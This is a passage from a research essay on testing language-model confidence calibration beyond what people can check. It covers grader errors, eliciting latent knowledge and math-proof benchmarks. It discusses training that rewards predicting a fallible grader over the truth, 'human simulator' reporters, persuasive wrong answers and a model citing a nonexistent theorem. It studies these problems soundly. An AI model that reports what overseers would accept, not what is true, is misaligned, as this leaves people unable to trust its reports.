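Multicalibration requires predictions to be calibrated within many overlapping groups, not just on average. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it to make predictions about people fairer. A bank's estimated probabilities of loan repayment can be calibrated for a disadvantaged community as a whole but too low for its qualified members. Multicalibration requires that, in each group and at each predicted value $v$, the average true probability is within a permitted error $\alpha$ of $v$, apart from a small fraction of cases.

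They also prove that an algorithm can learn such predictions from labelled examples. If each group in a collection $\mathcal{C}$ contains at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, the number of examples it needs is at most proportional to

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

Going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles this number. Halving $\gamma$ to cover smaller groups multiplies it by about 2.8.

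Multicalibration can also help with a new population if it is a different mix of familiar groups. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, use a weaker version of the condition. For every function $c$ in a chosen class, a predictor $\tilde p$ must satisfy

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[\,c(X)\,(Y - \tilde p(X))\,]\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

Suppose that the class includes the density ratio between the source and some target. Under covariate shift with overlap, weighting the source by this ratio gives averages for the target, so the condition becomes

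$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\tilde p(X)]\,\bigr| \le \alpha.$$

The average prediction on the target is then within $\alpha$ of the truth. Researchers don't need to know the target in advance, as long as the class contains the right ratio for it.

The full theorem allows for a class that doesn't contain it. Let $\Sigma$ be a set of models of how the source and target differ. If $\tilde p$ satisfies the condition for the density ratios that these models imply, then for any target and any model $\sigma$ in $\Sigma$,

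$$\text{error of } \tilde p \;\le\; \text{error of reweighting with the best-fitting model} + \alpha + \Delta(\sigma),$$

where $\Delta(\sigma)$ is the average error in the ratio that $\sigma$ implies. The theorem compares the predictor with reweighting, so it gives little assurance when reweighting itself fails.

The method worked well in a test on two American health surveys with different mixes of people. The 15-year death rate was 27.7% in the source survey and 17.6% in the target, so using the source's average would give an error of 10.1 points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points, an ordinary prediction model to 1.1, and a multicalibrated model to 0.5. In a separate test with simulated shifts, the multicalibrated model did well when its groups suited the type of shift, but one version had considerable errors when they didn't.

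Kim and colleagues describe predictions for a single subgroup as a case of extreme shift, because the target excludes everyone outside the subgroup. But the source survey included people from each subgroup. Someone who wants to trust a model on questions people can't check has the opposite problem, because the target contains questions that the source lacks.

The theorem is also about average predictions, and confidence can be right on average but wrong at every confidence level. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) gives conditions for multicalibration itself to carry over, but still assumes covariate shift. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) drops that assumption by allowing the relation between inputs and outcomes to change, but the grouping functions must then include density ratios that depend on both. For unchecked answers,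 the outcome is whether the answer is correct, so choosing these functions requires some idea of how the relation between inputs and correctness changes.

### Two scores that agree on every checked question

Suppose that questions come in six levels of difficulty and people can check the first four. A model's accuracy on these levels is 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%. Score A is a straight line through these figures, $100 - 10d$ percent at level $d$. Score B subtracts a further term that is zero at every checked level:

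$$B(d) = 100 - 10d - 0.3(d-1)(d-2)(d-3)(d-4).$$

| Level | Checked? | Score A (%) | Score B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | Yes | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | Yes | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| 5 | No | 50 | 43 |
| 6 | No | 40 | 4 |

Both scores are perfectly calibrated on the checked questions and have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC there, but at most one of them is calibrated at level 6. Grading a million more answers at the first four levels wouldn't show which. Requiring a smooth curve wouldn't either, because both curves are smooth.

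Most people would choose score A because it is simpler. That preference is often sensible, but the checked answers alone don't support it. Real confidence scores can diverge in a similar way. Wang and colleagues found that estimators with nearly equal AUROCs on one checkpoint performed very differently on another.

### The case for extrapolating

Score B shows that extrapolation from checked questions to unchecked ones could fail, but not that failure is likely. All induction goes beyond its data. For example, tomorrow's trivia questions are also unchecked today, and no theorem guarantees that a model will stay calibrated on them. If the lack of a guarantee were enough to reject a conclusion, people could never rely on any test of a model, or on most of science.

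This argument is right that certainty is the wrong standard. But people who trust a model on tomorrow's trivia have seen it answer many similar questions, and they will find out if its calibration gets worse. Past the verification limit, a mistaken extrapolation can go unnoticed indefinitely. Applying the argument there requires a reason to think that what prevents people from checking an answer has little to do with what makes the model wrong. This might be true of chemistry questions that people can't check only because the necessary instrument doesn't exist yet. It is less plausible for arguments that are too long and complicated for people to check, since length and complexity could also cause the model's mistakes.

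A stable trend across many levels of difficulty is better evidence. If overconfidence grew by 3 points at each of ten levels, an eleventh level with 40 points of overconfidence would be surprising. The trend would be more convincing if it also appeared in other subjects and models, and if results at the easier levels had correctly predicted results at the harder ones.

One method Garg and colleagues tested assumes that accuracy falls by as many points as average confidence does. On kinds of living things absent from the training images, its accuracy estimates were off by 24 points on average. Fitting a line to the method's results on familiar kinds reduced this error to 13 points, so the trend helped, but more than half of the error remained.

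Extending a trend past the verification limit is harder because people would have to know how difficult the unchecked questions are, and the most precise measures of difficulty need graded answers. The trend also can't stay straight forever. If accuracy has fallen to 60% and keeps dropping by 10 points per level, it will reach zero after six more levels, so the line must bend by then, and the checked levels may not show where.

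A known mechanism would be stronger evidence than a trend, because it would explain why the pattern should continue. For example, scientists use radiocarbon dating on objects far older than any written record because they know that carbon-14 decays at a constant rate. Even so, some early dates were wrong by centuries, because the method also assumed that the amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere had stayed constant, when in fact it had varied.

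Logic is the simplest way to connect a language model's calibration on checked questions to its calibration on unchecked ones. If an argument has 50 steps and each has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that any step is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are related. Calibration on single steps could therefore support confidence in an argument that nobody can follow as a whole, provided that its steps are like the ones people have checked. The same calculation gives no useful limit for an argument with 5,000 steps.

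Most answers don't divide into steps this neatly. For those, researchers would need to identify what produces the model's confidence and show that this process tracks correctness on both checked and unchecked questions. On unfamiliar questions, confidence seems mostly to follow how consistent the model's outputs are. Researchers can measure consistency even on questions nobody can check, but they can't measure how often the consistent answers to those questions are right.

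## Does trained confidence predict the truth or the grader's verdict?

Training on graded answers rewards a model for predicting the grader's verdict, which is the same as predicting the truth only if the grader makes no mistakes. The difference is too small to notice on easy questions but can be large on hard ones, where the model will still look perfectly calibrated when scored by the grader whose mistakes it has learned. Developers can reduce the problem by training only on questions that people grade reliably, but the model could then learn to predict either the truth or the grader's verdict, and experiments on which one it learns have given mixed results.

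### What an imperfect grader rewards

A scoring rule is proper if a model gets the best average score by giving the true probability of the event being scored. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses the Brier score to train models to state their confidence because that score is proper. But the score depends on the grader's label, so it rewards the model for giving the probability that the grader will mark the answer correct.

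Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, and the grader passes wrong answers at rate $a$ and fails right ones at rate $b$. An answer can pass by being right and escaping a mistaken fail, or by being wrong and slipping through. The probability of a pass is therefore

$$m = p(1-b) + (1-p)a.$$

If the model states confidence $c$ and the label $L$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average Brier score is

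$$\mathbb{E}[(c-L)^2] = (c-m)^2 + m(1-m).$$

This is lowest when $c = m$, whatever the value of $p$.

For example, let $p$ be 0.30, $a$ be 0.50 and $b$ be 0.05. Then $m$ is 0.285 + 0.35 = 0.635, so the best-scoring confidence is 63.5%. If the same grader tests the model's calibration, it will pass 63.5% of the answers and the model will seem perfectly calibrated, although it is overconfident by 33.5 points. A model that gave the correct 30% would seem underconfident by the same amount, and further training would raise its confidence.

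The error in the best-scoring confidence is $m - p = a(1-p) - bp$. A lenient grader therefore teaches overconfidence, especially where most answers are wrong, and a strict one can teach underconfidence. Here are three invented sets of questions, with all figures in percent:

| Questions | Chance of being right | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Best-scoring confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
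| Easy | 95 | 2 | 1 | 94.2 |
| Medium | 60 | 20 | 5 | 65.0 |
| Hard | 30 | 50 | 5 | 63.5 |

On the easy questions, the truth and the verdict differ by less than one point, so whichever of the two a model had learned to predict, it would do about equally well in training and in any test on easy questions. From the medium row to the hard row, accuracy halves but the best-scoring confidence barely changes, so a grader can also produce something like the hard-easy effect.

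The grader's error rates can also vary from answer to answer. Suppose half of the hard answers are persuasive and half are clumsy, and the grader passes 90% of the wrong persuasive answers but only 10% of the wrong clumsy ones. If 30% of each kind are right, the best-scoring confidence is 91.5% for persuasive answers and 35.5% for clumsy ones. Measured against the grader's labels, confidence would discriminate well, even though it would only be separating persuasive answers from clumsy ones.

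Reinforcement learning can also change which answers the model gives. Damani and colleagues used a reward that subtracts the Brier score from the usual right-or-wrong reward. When an imperfect grader supplies the labels, the best average reward for an answer is $m^2$. Suppose the model can choose between the hard answer above and a second answer that is right half the time but whose mistakes are easy to spot, so that $a$ is 0.10 and $b$ is still 0.05. The second answer has an $m$ of 0.525 and a best average reward of 0.28, compared with 0.40 for the first. Training therefore favours the first answer, although it is less likely to be right.

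### How often graders are wrong

The 50% in the example is invented, and one measured rate on hard proofs is much lower. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) used GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 contained critical errors, and GPT-5 passed seven of them, which makes $a$ about 15%. Giving GPT-5 a correct solution or taking a majority vote over five judgements didn't fix the problem, so its mistakes weren't just random.

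Graders can also be too strict. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had a model review each solution to a textbook problem eight times, and accepted the solution only if no review found a substantive error. Eight reviews should catch more wrong proofs than one, but they also make a right proof more likely to fail. If each review independently had a 3% chance of finding a false error, about 22% of right proofs would fail. Suppose such a grader also passed 6% of wrong proofs. A model that is right 60% of the time would then learn to state about 49% confidence, so grading errors can produce underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

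A grader can also reject a correct answer by expecting more than the question requires. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 errors that an AI judge had found in AI-written proofs and overturned three. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer published one and marked them down for omitting a case that the statement didn't ask for.

Human experts also disagree about proofs. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026), two experts graded 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad, after the researchers had inserted errors into the solutions. On a scale from 0 to 7, the experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their agreement was 0.76 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

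No model agreed with the expert grades that well. Agreement stayed below 0.70 when the models had a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them. Three of the four models that the researchers studied most closely were too generous even with the reference solution, by roughly 1.4 to 2.2 points on average with the simplest method. Ospanov and colleagues note that reviewers of new theorems usually have no reference solution or marking scheme, so the results without them are more relevant to new research.

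Graders agree more often when they only pass or fail a solution. Ospanov and colleagues cite agreement of about 90.4% for mathematics competitions. If two graders make mistakes independently and equally often, each is wrong about 5% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, each could be wrong much more often, because two graders who make the same mistake still agree.

High agreement can also partly reflect chance. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged whether review comments on papers from Nature-family journals were correct. Pairs of scientists agreed 85.8% of the time, but their kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, was only 0.28. Kappa was low because the scientists judged most comments correct, so they would often have agreed by chance. In *GTBench* (2026), two experts who graded graduate-level proofs in graph theory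 had kappas of 0.57 and 0.52, which the paper calls moderate.

Better grading takes a lot of time. *QEDBENCH* (2026) recruited 48 experts to grade university-level proofs, assigned two to each proof where possible, and used a third to settle disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), the benchmark showed that model judges sometimes gave nearly perfect scores to false derivations.

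Some researchers accept a fairly high error rate from model graders. *Evaluating Frontier LLMs on PhD-Level Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) has people recheck a fifth of a model grader's verdicts, and keeps the model's verdicts on the full set if people disagree with no more than 20% of the sample. At that limit, if every disagreement were a wrong proof that the model had passed, measured accuracy would be 20 points too high. Written answer keys can also be unreliable. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a human review found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths questions.

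All these error rates come from answers that somebody could eventually check. On questions too hard for people to check, nobody can measure $a$ or $b$, because that requires knowing which answers are really right.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

If the error rates are known, an imperfect grader isn't a serious obstacle. Rearranging the formula gives

$$p = \frac{m-a}{1-a-b},$$

provided that $a + b$ is less than 1. In the example, (0.635 − 0.50) / 0.45 = 0.30, which recovers the true chance of being right. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes a correction of this kind for each confidence bin, assuming that the label errors are random and uniform. It needs only the average error rate in a bin, so nobody has to find out which individual labels are wrong.

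This is a good answer to random mistakes at a known rate. It is much less useful when the rate is uncertain. The table shows the corrected figure for the hard questions, where the true rate of passing wrong answers is 50%, if researchers assume other rates and keep $b$ at 5%:

| Assumed rate of passing wrong answers (%) | Corrected chance of being right (%) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 66 |
| 40 | 43 |
| 50 | 30 |
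| 60 | 10 |

Researchers who measured the grader's error rate on easy questions would get something like the first row, and correcting with it would slightly worsen the overconfidence by raising the figure from 63.5% to 66%. Even an estimate within 10 points of the truth could give any figure from 10% to 43%. As $a + b$ approaches 1, the labels depend less on whether the answer is right, and small errors in the estimated rates matter more.

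Adding graders helps if their mistakes are independent and each is usually right. If three graders each pass 20% of wrong answers independently, a majority of them will pass about 10%. But if an argument is misleading enough that each grader passes it 60% of the time, a majority will pass it about 65% of the time. If all three overlook the same error, a majority vote doesn't help.

Calibrating a model to majority votes can also make it more certain than its graders. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks on which people legitimately disagree, so its target is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator would give a label. In an invented example, annotators split 70 to 30 on one group of cases, but the majority label was always the same. Recalibrating a classifier on majority labels cut its ECE against those labels from 3.25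 to 1.11 points, but raised its ECE against the full range of annotators from 6.26 to 9.64. The target is still human opinion, but the example shows that calibration can improve against one set of labels while getting worse against another.

### Training only on reliable answers

If a developer trains only on questions where graders make almost no mistakes, the reward favours neither the grader's verdict nor the truth over the other. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond.

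An AI system operates the vault and can predict what its cameras will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and a few of them would let a thief take the diamond while the cameras still show it in place. The system's predictions take the theft into account, so in some sense it has the information. The developers add a component, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

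Two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A direct translator turns the system's conclusions about the vault into an answer people can understand. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. When a thief leaves a convincing fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

The direct translator would give $p$ as its confidence, and the human simulator would give $m$. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people labelling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the training data better, because it copies the mistake. They mostly set such mistakes aside, since the two reporters fit the training data equally well even if every label is right.

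The comparison is inexact because the report covers cases in which the system has the right answer, whereas a model may be unsure of its answers. On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence often follows a third thing, the consistency of the model's answers, which may match neither the truth nor the grader's verdict.

Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, published earlier in 2021, had proposed a way to test the question. Researchers would take a model that has learned to predict both English and French text and train it to answer questions in English about French sentences. People would supply correct answers about grammar and word meanings but not about tone. Bilingual speakers would then check the model's answers about tone. Since the model already uses tone to predict French text, wrong answers would suggest that it hadn't learned to report the information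 it uses.

Christiano thought the experiment was more likely to work if people also rewarded plausible answers about tone, without knowing whether they were right. This would rule out nonsense, leaving models that tell the truth or make up convincing answers. Even so, he put the chance of a strong positive result at only about 50%. A sceptical commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%, and warned that rewarding plausibility could hide the problem. In the formula, a grader who can judge only plausibility has a high $a$.

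### Which target models learn

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, ran an experiment similar to the vault example. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name Bob did. For example, with Bob in the prompt, a model would call a sum correct only if its first digit was one too high. They fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

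They then trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using only Alice prompts from the easiest quarter of the questions. They tested the probes on the hardest quarter with Bob in the prompt, where the model's own answers were unreliable. The best method had an average AUROC of 0.79. Probes trained on the mistaken answers scored 0.53, and probes trained on correct answers scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best method closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores.

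This is good evidence that training on easy questions can produce a probe that follows the truth on harder ones, even when the model's output doesn't. But the result varied by subject. The same method closed 92% of the gap when the task was to judge whether a review was positive, and only 40% on science questions. The layer the probe reads also matters. Probes in the middle layers usually followed the truth, while those in later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues' rule for choosing a layer uses only results on familiar questions, so it could be applied without labels for the hard ones.

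Their setup may have made the truth easier to find than it would be in practice. The models first learned from ordinary text, then were briefly fine-tuned to make mistakes that followed simple rules when a particular name appeared. A model trained for a long time on flawed verdicts might not keep the truth and the verdicts so separate. A high AUROC also doesn't show that a probe is calibrated.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) later found more failures in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which tested methods that use either easy labelled questions or no labels at all. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a right and a wrong solution to arithmetic problems, and added to the prompt that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. By comparison, extra punctuation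 usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2.

They also used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. This included a probe trained on correct labels for easy comparisons between numbers. In another test, on Llama 3.1 70B, the methods were about as confident about political value judgements, which had no agreed right answer, as about solutions to maths problems.

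The experiments used a character's opinion rather than a grader's verdict, and the models had no training as assistants and answered without reasoning first. Still, the results show that a method can follow someone's view instead of the truth even when nobody rewards it for that. Canavan and colleagues add that such a failure could go unnoticed in real use, since people turn to these methods when they have no labels.

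### Is the truth easier to learn?

There is a reasonable case that models will tend to learn to report the truth. To predict human verdicts, a model has to represent how people reason and where they go wrong, whereas to report the truth it may only need to translate what it has already worked out. Christiano and colleagues consider this argument and suggest that penalising complexity in training might favour the second kind of model, which they call the direct translator.

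They also give a counterexample. The complexity of imitating a person depends on the person, so it stays the same as the AI system grows. If the system comes to represent the world with concepts very different from human ones, translating them could become more and more complicated, until imitation is simpler. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later post about the same problem, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. The post's counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers by choosing at random among the possibilities a person would find reasonable.

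A related argument in the comments on Christiano's proposal is that each additional consistency check rules out more ways of being wrong, so answering truthfully may eventually be the easiest way to pass them all. The sceptic replied that many partly inaccurate ways of answering would also pass, and that nothing in the checks would favour complete accuracy over any of them.

Some experiments support the optimistic side. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) had a model label questions itself, without human help, on a task that models do much better than people. Five human annotators got 60% right. The method got 80%, the same as with correct labels. Prompting the model with the annotators' labels did worse, so human verdicts were limiting what the model could do.

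The method works only if the concept is already prominent in the model. It failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentions the sun, because nothing in the model connects the sun with quality. Truth is surely a more natural concept than that, but Canavan and colleagues' results suggest it isn't always the most prominent one.

Mallen and colleagues found that their probes closed more of the gap in more capable models, the opposite of what the complexity counterexample predicts. But their largest model had 12 billion parameters and answered questions that people understand well. The counterexample concerns systems whose concepts are very different from human ones, so the trend could hold for today's models and reverse in later ones.

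## How can calibration be tested where answers cannot yet be checked?

The most direct test is to record a model's confidence now and check its answers later. Several recent exercises in research mathematics come close, but none is known to have recorded the model's numerical confidence in each answer. They show how many answers passed checking, which isn't enough to measure calibration. Other tests hide answers that people already have, or look for contradictions that can be found without knowing the correct answers. These tests can expose bad calibration, but they can't establish that a model is well calibrated on questions nobody can check.

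### Recording confidence now and checking later

Calibration can be tested by scoring a model's answers later, once they can be checked, as weather forecasters do with their forecasts every day. For open problems, researchers would choose a list in advance, have the model answer every problem on it, and record each answer with the date and the model's confidence in it. They would also have to decide beforehand what counts as correct, because "this conjecture is true" and "this proof of it is valid" have different probabilities. Once experts had checked enough answers, the researchers would compare the model's confidence with its accuracy.

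Mathematics suits such tests because experts can often judge a proof they couldn't have found. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. *First Proof* (2026) used ten questions that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not yet published. The organisers posted the answers in encrypted form and revealed them about a week later. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's attempt, and *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's.

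In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran four AI systems on ten new questions and recruited 30 experts to referee the results. Then in October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

| Exercise | Answers put forward | Answers that survived | Who checked |
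|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 212, of which 200 could be graded | 63 technically correct, including 13 that addressed the intended problem | Mathematicians on the team, then internal and outside experts |
| First Proof, first batch: Google DeepMind | 12, from two versions of the agent | 9 | At least two academic mathematicians per problem, some partly affiliated with Google |
| First Proof, first batch: OpenAI | 10 attempts | At least 5 that OpenAI thought had a high chance of being correct | OpenAI and outside experts |
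| First Proof, second batch | 39, at least 5 of them openly incomplete | 17 | Two or three referees per answer, who didn't know which system wrote it |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | 722, on 372 problems | Unknown, with 3 withdrawn after a day | Varies by result, with computer-checked proofs for some |

Measuring calibration requires the model's stated confidence as well as these survival rates. On the Erdős problems, 63 of the graded answers (31.5%) were technically correct. Aletheia would have been well calibrated if it had stated 30% confidence in each answer, but overconfident by almost 60 points if it had stated 90%.

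Aletheia made a cruder judgement, using a verifier inside the agent to review each answer. The verifier put forward 212 of the 700. Nobody had time to grade the other 488, so we don't know how many correct answers it rejected and can't calculate its discrimination.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as correct. Fifty of the 63 technically correct answers solved a version of the problem that Erdős hadn't intended, often a trivial one. If those count as wrong, accuracy falls from 31.5% to 6.5%. A proof-checking program wouldn't have caught them, because it can confirm a proof of the wrong statement. The number of seemingly new solutions also fell from nine to five as the team and outside experts searched the literature. A later survey, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), counts four.

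### Confidence expressed in other ways

The First Proof exercises produced some records of confidence, mostly from people rather than models. Google DeepMind's team emailed the organisers its answers less than an hour before the deadline, along with its own estimate of which were correct. Testing a model's calibration once the answers can be checked requires a dated record like this, but with the model's own estimates.

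The team also chose the better of the two agents' answers to each problem, partly using its own expertise. A majority of the experts consulted judged each of the six chosen answers correct, but the two agents together got only nine out of 12. Someone without experts to choose between the answers would need the model's confidence to match the nine-out-of-12 rate. Not all six verdicts were unanimous, since two of the seven experts who read the answer to Problem 8 thought it left out too much detail to count as correct.

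OpenAI stated its confidence in words, based on its own judgment and that of outside experts. The company first thought its answer to Problem 2 was likely correct and later concluded that it was wrong. A phrase such as "a high chance of being correct" is hard to score, because one reader may take it to mean 70% and another 95%.

In the second batch, some AI systems admitted that their proofs were incomplete. The referees' reports describe at least five such answers, and all five were rejected. The admissions were therefore informative, but only 17 of the other 34 answers passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions.

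The instructions may have discouraged ChatGPT 5.5 Pro from admitting that a proof was incomplete. Its prompt included the instruction to "not return until a complete proof is achieved". The reports describe none of its ten answers as openly incomplete, although five failed. On one geometry problem, it cited a theorem that matched the statement it had to prove, but the cited paper contains no such theorem.

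Only one of the ten statements that contributors registered in advance included numerical probabilities. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang, who wrote Problem 8, put the chance that an advanced AI system would find the right answer and construction at 60–70%, and the chance that it would verify the construction clearly and correctly at 40–50%. No system's answer passed. This is weak evidence about Payne and Wang's calibration, because an event with a 40–50% chance fails to happen at least half the time.

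OpenAI's 722 manuscripts are the largest set of answers, but most of the checking has yet to be done. Three were withdrawn because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The share still posted, 99.6%, doesn't measure how many are correct, since a manuscript can remain posted simply because no expert has read it closely. OpenAI itself cautions that results without a computer-checked proof may contain mistakes (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

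### Settled problems are not a random sample

Epoch AI quotes the mathematician Terence Tao on the evidence from AI's mathematical breakthroughs: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI tested five AI systems on Erdős problems with a budget of $300 per problem, and GPT-6 Astra solved 3% while the others solved none. OpenAI did disclose how many problems it gave the model that produced its manuscripts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that there were about 4,000, so the 372 with results make up roughly 9%.

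Disclosing every attempt doesn't remove the selection, because people settle some problems much sooner than others. The Erdős study concludes that the problems Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. One was almost the same as a question from a 2012 contest that helped select China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 open problems and states 80% confidence every time. Half of the problems are tractable and half are deep, and ten years later people have settled many more of the tractable ones:

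| Problems | Number | Model's accuracy (%) | Settled after ten years | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tractable | 500 | 90 | 300 | 200 |
| Deep | 500 | 40 | 25 | 475 |
| All | 1,000 | 65 | 325 | 675 |

On the 325 settled problems, the model got 270 + 10 = 280 right, or 86%, so it looks underconfident by 6 points. On the problems that are still open, its accuracy is 55%, so it is overconfident by 25 points. Delayed checking therefore leads to the wrong conclusion about the model's calibration, even though the labels are accurate.

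Which problems get scored can also depend on whether the model is right. A correct proof settles a problem, but a flawed one usually leaves it open, so scoring only the settled problems counts the model's successes and leaves out most of its failures. Experts can avoid this bias by grading every proof, whether or not the problem has been settled.

False conjectures may also be settled sooner than true ones, because a single counterexample is enough. Some evidence comes from *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (Jenne, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI models on 200 conjectures from recent mathematics papers, with up to three attempts at each. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. They found 70% of the counterexamples on the first attempt, compared with 60% of the proofs. If this pattern holds more widely, a model that tends to believe conjectures will look worse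 on early results than it is.

The study avoids one kind of selection by drawing its conjectures at random. But no expert checked the 125 proposed solutions. A new instance of the same model reviewed each one, and 84% passed. Some of the counterexamples also relied on cases that whoever posed the conjecture probably meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point.

A better test would combine this random sample with a recorded confidence for each answer and expert grading of a random subset. The median attempt cost less than $2, but grading is expensive, as the second batch of First Proof needed two or three specialists for each answer. A random subset would still represent all the answers that experts can grade, including those to open problems, but not answers that no expert can judge.

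### How many answers are enough?

Even without selection, small samples give only a rough idea of calibration. If a share $a$ of $n$ independent answers is correct, the standard error of that share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

If 80 of 100 answers given with 90% confidence are correct, the standard error is 4 points, and the true accuracy is probably between about 72% and 88%. The same 80% means much less with fewer answers:

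| Answers given with 90% confidence | Correct | Standard error (points) | Chance of a result this low if the model is calibrated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 12.6 | 26 |
| 25 | 20 | 8.0 | 10 |
| 100 | 80 | 4.0 | 0.2 |

These figures apply to a single confidence level. If a hundred answers are spread evenly over ten levels, each level has ten, so the first row is closer to what researchers would have.

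Answers are also rarely independent. The one sign error behind three withdrawals is an example, and the 39 answers in the second batch of First Proof covered only ten problems. If answers come in groups of $m$ and the correlation within a group is $\rho$, then $n$ answers are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. A hundred answers in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 40, and the standard error rises from 4 points to 6.

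Collecting more answers takes time, and developers release new models in the meantime. A result that arrives five years later describes a model that few people still use. The result may not apply well to that model's successors, since Wang and colleagues found that a confidence method can work on one checkpoint and fail on another. Delayed checking is therefore more useful for testing whether a general method works than for certifying a particular model.

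### Backtesting on questions with answers

Researchers can already test how well calibration extrapolates to harder questions by using questions with known answers. They sort the questions by difficulty and hide the answers above a cut-off. They then fit the relation between confidence and accuracy below the cut-off, use it to predict calibration above the cut-off, and compare the prediction with the hidden answers. They can repeat the test with higher cut-offs. If a method keeps predicting calibration correctly at the next level of difficulty, there is some reason to trust its prediction for the level after that.

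Xu and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on high school, college and expert questions allow a very small version of this. If its calibration error grows by the same number of points at each step, the first two levels predict the third:

| Subject | High school error | College error | Predicted expert error | Actual expert error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 20.6 | 25.3 | 30.0 | 43.4 |
| Chemistry | 12.5 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 48.5 |
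| Biology | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 20.1 |

The prediction for chemistry is almost exact, but the predictions for physics and biology are 13 and 15 points too low. Testing only chemistry would have made the method look more reliable than it is. Three levels are too few for a proper test, though, and there is no reason to think the step from high school to college is as large as the step from college to expert.

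The experiments by Ma and colleagues and by Hager and colleagues also tested only one step from easy questions to harder ones. Neither raised the difficulty cut-off through a series of levels, and it is unclear whether anyone has done so for language models.

A full backtest would need a measure of difficulty that doesn't use the hidden answers, which rules out item response theory. Expert ratings or the time a skilled person needs to answer would be cruder measures, but they wouldn't depend on the hidden answers. Researchers would also have to choose their method before seeing those answers. If they tried 20 curves and reported the one that predicted best, its success could be luck.

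Researchers could also split the answers by how hard they are to check, which is closer to the real problem. They could calibrate a model on answers that graders judged quickly and unanimously, then test it on answers that experts could settle only after long work or disagreement. This would show whether the features that make an answer hard to check also make the model overconfident.

No backtest can cover the last step, from the hardest questions people can check to the ones they can't. Scores A and B in the earlier example would do equally well in every backtest.

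### Checking for contradictions

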